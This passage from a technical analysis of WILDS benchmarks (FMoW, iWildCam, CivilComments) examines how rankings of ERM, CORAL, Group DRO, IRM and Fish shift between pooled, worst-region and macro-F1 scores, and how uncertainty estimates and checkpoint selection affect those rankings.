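Africa is the worst region for all four methods. CORAL rises from last place on the pooled score to second on worst-region accuracy, but the runs vary too much to support this change in rank. None of the differences in worst-region accuracy is much more than twice its standard error, so the four methods are hard to tell apart in Africa. They are easier to tell apart on the pooled score, where CORAL is clearly lower than ERM.

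CORAL's accuracy is about three points lower than ERM's in Asia, Europe and Oceania and 2.4 points lower in the Americas, but only 0.6 points lower in Africa. CORAL therefore has the smallest gap between pooled and worst-region accuracy, 18.8 points compared with 20.7 for ERM, and would rank first by that measure even though it is not more accurate than ERM in any region.

The ranking by worst-region accuracy also changes with the test set. On the 2013–2016 validation images, IRM is second, CORAL third and Group DRO last. On images from the training years, pooled and worst-region accuracy give the same order: ERM, Group DRO, IRM, CORAL. Wizwand's *Infrastructure classification on FMOW WILDS (test)*, a page that collects published results, lists another set of scores, dated April 2021, for the same network. In that set, CORAL scores lowest on both measures, with 50.5% pooled and 30.5% in the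 worst region.

### Why the scores can disagree

Classifying one more photo correctly in iWildCam's OOD test set raises accuracy by about 0.002 percentage points. The effect on macro F1, which weights every species equally, depends on the species. Suppose the test set contains 100 classes, and a model misses all five photos of one rare species. If it then identifies one of them, the F1 for that species rises from 0 to 0.33, and macro F1 rises by a third of a percentage point. To raise accuracy by the same amount, the model would have to classify about 140 more photos correctly.

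Mistakes on common classes can also lower the F1 of rare ones. Suppose the model finds all five photos of the rare species but also gives that label to 15 of 15,000 empty photos. Only one empty photo in a thousand is wrong, and accuracy falls by 0.04 points. But the species' F1 is only

2 × 5 / (2 × 5 + 15) = 0.40

Koh and colleagues report that label reweighting lowers macro F1, although it gives every species equal weight in training just as macro F1 does in scoring. If a species has only ten training photos, reweighting gives each of them about 4,800 times the weight of each of the 48,021 empty training photos. A model could memorize those ten photos, backgrounds included, and then label too many other photos as that species. That could explain the lower score, but the paper doesn't test whether it does.

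Group DRO concentrates on the training camera with the highest loss, which need not help rare species either. If p_d(y) is the share of photos at camera d that show species y, then

loss at camera d = Σ_y p_d(y) × average loss on species y at camera d

Suppose the worst camera has 95 photos of impalas, with an average loss of 1, and five of caracals, with an average loss of 3. The camera's average loss is 1.10. Halving the loss on caracals lowers the camera's loss by 0.075, while cutting the loss on impalas by a tenth lowers it by 0.095. So the easiest way to improve the worst camera is often to improve on its most common animal.

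The camera with the highest loss may have no rare species. Irie and colleagues found that half of the cameras have fewer than five labels, so giving one camera more weight usually means giving more weight to a few species. A camera could also have the highest loss because many of its empty frames are mislabeled as animals, and a model can only lower that loss by learning the labeling errors.

Sampling every training camera equally often can also lower accuracy on rare species. A camera with 5,000 photos would supply 3.9% of the images in ordinary training but only 0.4% with equal sampling. If a rare species appears mostly at that camera, the model trains on images of it about one-ninth as often.

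The top-ranked model can change when the training method and the score target the same groups. In CivilComments, another WILDS dataset, a model classifies online comments as toxic or non-toxic. The main score is the lowest accuracy on any group of toxic or non-toxic comments that mention a particular demographic identity. ERM has the highest average accuracy, at 92.2%, but only 56.0% in the worst group. Koh and colleagues trained Group DRO on four groups, defined by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions Black identity. That model scored 89.9% on average and 70.0% in the worst group.

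Giving toxic and non-toxic comments equal total weight, without Group DRO, was enough for most of that gain, reaching 69.2% in the worst group. Equal weights are easier to learn from with two large classes than with 182 labels, many of which have only a few photos.

### How uncertain is macro F1?

The spread between training runs leaves out another source of uncertainty: a different set of test photos would give different scores. Miller and colleagues estimate it with their coin-toss margins for each species. If δ_i is the margin for species i, and C is the number of classes in the test set, the margin for macro F1 is

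(δ_1 + … + δ_C) / (C × √C)

The formula for the margin assumes a coin with even odds because a share near 50% is the hardest to measure precisely. F1 always lies between precision and recall, so a margin wide enough for both should also be wide enough for F1. The formula works well for recall, which is calculated over the photos of the species, but it is less reliable for precision, which is calculated over the photos the model gives that label. If a species has 50 photos but the model names it only four times, its precision is much less certain than the formula implies.

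In an invented test set of 100 species, 40 species have ten photos each, 30 have a hundred and 30 have a thousand. The margins of error for a species in these groups are about 31, 10 and 3 points, and the average over all 100 species is 16.3. Dividing that average by the square root of the number of species gives a margin of 1.6 points for macro F1, nearly as large as CORAL's lead over ERM.

The more common way to estimate uncertainty is the bootstrap. It draws a new test set of the same size at random from the old one, allowing repeats, then recalculates the score and does this many times. Miller and colleagues avoided it because some rare species would vanish from the new test sets, which biases macro F1. A species with n photos is missing from about e⁻ⁿ of the draws:

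| Photos of the species | Share of draws without it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.7% |

Suppose a model has a macro F1 of 31 over 100 classes, and ten of those classes are species with only one photo each, which the model gets wrong. Each bootstrap sample would leave out 3.7 of the ten on average. The remaining classes would average about 32.2, so the bootstrap would overstate macro F1 by more than a point.

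A single rare species can move the average by about as much. With 100 classes, a species that one model always recognizes and another never does adds a full point to the gap between their averages. Two such species would reverse CORAL's lead over ERM in macro F1. If each had one test photo, that ranking would depend on two photos, whereas CORAL's lead in accuracy corresponds to about 730.

Two models tested on the same photos share much of the same sampling error, so the difference between their scores may be more certain than their separate margins of error suggest. Comparing their predictions species by species would show whether a lead comes from many species or only a few.

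For FMoW's worst-region accuracy, Miller and colleagues use the ordinary 95% interval of whichever region scores lowest. This ignores the bias from picking the lowest of several noisy scores, but that bias matters little when one region is more than 20 points behind the rest.

### Choosing a model by one score or the other

A training run produces many versions of a model, called checkpoints. Irie and colleagues found that the validation score used to choose among them affects the published results. The official WILDS code evaluates an iWildCam model only after each full pass through the training photos, or about every 8,100 steps. Irie and colleagues evaluated the model every 1,000 steps and kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy and the one with the best macro F1.

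Checking more often raised the best accuracy on the validation cameras from 64.7% to 66.6%, and the best macro F1 from 36.2 to 38.3. The choice of score then made a similar difference:

| Checkpoint chosen by | Accuracy, validation cameras (%) | Macro F1, validation cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.6 | 36.6 |
| Macro F1 | 64.1 | 38.3 |

Both rows come from the same training runs, yet they differ by 2.5 points in accuracy and 1.7 in macro F1. These differences are about as large as CORAL's leads over ERM at the test cameras. So a paper that reports the best checkpoint for each score could appear to beat one that reports a single checkpoint, even if both use the same training method. Irie and colleagues want papers to state how their checkpoints were chosen, but they don't recommend separate models for each score.

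For FMoW, they also varied the batch size and the learning rate. The last ERM setting in the table triples the original learning rate and checks the model every 200 steps. Fish, the method in the bottom row, favors training steps that help several domains at once.

| Method and batch size | Checkpoint chosen by | Pooled, test (%) | Worst region, validation (%) | Worst region, test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
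| ERM, 64 | pooled | 52.6 | 47.6 | 30.9 |
| ERM, 64 | worst region | 51.9 | 50.2 | 31.4 |
| ERM, 32 | pooled | 53.3 | 48.1 | 33.4 |
| ERM, 32 | worst region | 52.5 | 51.0 | 33.6 |
| ERM, 20 | pooled | 53.8 | 49.6 | 33.8 |
| ERM, 20 | worst region | 52.5 | 52.4 | 34.4 |
| ERM, 20, higher learning rate | pooled | 55.6 | 51.4 | 34.2 |
| ERM, 20, higher learning rate | worst region | 55.6 | 52.5 | 34.8 |
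| Fish | not stated | 51.8 | 49.5 | 34.6 |

Choosing the checkpoint by worst-region accuracy raises that score by an average of 2.4 points on the validation images but only 0.5 on the test images. It also lowers pooled test accuracy by up to 1.3 points. Part of the validation gain is probably luck, and a real improvement may not carry over to the later years in the test set. Irie and colleagues conclude that developers have no reliable score to guide them and that this problem is clearer on iWildCam than on FMoW.

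Whether the choice of score changes the winner between ERM and Fish depends on ERM's settings. The original ERM baseline is 1.2 points ahead of Fish in pooled accuracy but 2.3 points behind in the worst region. The retuned ERM model is 3.8 points ahead in pooled accuracy and matches Fish in the worst region. Retuning raised ERM's worst-region accuracy by 3.4 points, more than the whole range among the four original methods. Fish might improve with the same tuning, so this doesn't prove that ERM is the better method.

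### Tuning on familiar or new data

Researchers also have to decide whether to take validation images from familiar or new conditions. Koh and colleagues compared the two for ERM. They used each kind of validation set to pick the best checkpoint for every combination of settings, and then the best combination.

| Dataset and score | Test set | Tuned on ID data | Tuned on OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|
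| iWildCam, macro F1 | ID | 47.2 (2.0) | 47.0 (1.4) |
| iWildCam, macro F1 | OOD | 29.8 (0.6) | 31.0 (1.3) |
| FMoW, worst-region accuracy (%) | ID | 58.0 (0.5) | 57.4 (0.2) |
| FMoW, worst-region accuracy (%) | OOD | 31.9 (0.8) | 32.8 (0.5) |

Tuning on OOD data raises the OOD score by 1.2 points on iWildCam and 0.9 on FMoW, and slightly lowers the score on in-distribution data. Both gains are less than twice their standard errors, but they are about as large as several of the differences between training methods. A fair ranking therefore requires tuning every method on the same kind of data.

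Koh and colleagues note that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found the opposite on DomainBed, another collection of datasets for testing generalization, where tuning on familiar data gave better results on new data. This may be because DomainBed has fewer domains and they differ more, as cartoons and photos do. Validation accuracy on cartoons may be a poor guide to test accuracy on photos, while two random groups of cameras should be more alike.

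### Do newer entries swap places?

For iWildCam, only a partial check is possible because the two lists of results are incomplete. HyperAI's *Image Classification On Iwildcam2020 Wilds*, another page of collected results, lists accuracy for six methods, and the supplement to the FLYP paper (Goyal, 2023) lists macro F1 for leading entries. The only newer method in both lists is ABSGD, which gives more weight to individual training photos with a high loss.

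ABSGD and Group DRO have the same accuracy, 72.7%, but ABSGD's macro F1 is 33.0 and Group DRO's is 23.9. ABSGD is 0.6 points behind CORAL in accuracy and 0.2 points ahead in macro F1. Which of the two ranks first therefore depends on the score used, but these differences are smaller than the spread between runs.

COSMO, which treats species recognition as a search for links in a knowledge graph, has the highest accuracy in HyperAI's list, at 74.5%, but the list doesn't include its macro F1. Goyal doesn't report accuracy for the CLIP models, so we can't tell from these lists whether the models would rank differently by accuracy than by macro F1. FLYP, the model soup and ordinary fine-tuning rank in the same order by macro F1 at familiar and new cameras.

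On Wizwand's list for FMoW, the model with the highest average accuracy, at 74.8%, is a blend of CLIP and a fine-tuned copy of CLIP. The list gives no worst-region score for this model. The 74.8% may have been measured on images from the training years, since it is well above the pooled accuracies on later images in other comparisons.

Among newer models with both pooled and worst-region accuracy reported on FMoW, different models rank first on the two scores. The model soup has higher pooled accuracy than Freeze-Embed but lower worst-region accuracy. The clearest case is Crasto and Rolf's comparison, in which ERM ranks first by pooled accuracy and D³G with GeoCLIP ranks first by worst-region accuracy. The D³G model leads ERM by 8.2 points in worst-region accuracy, several times the usual spread between runs in the original benchmark.
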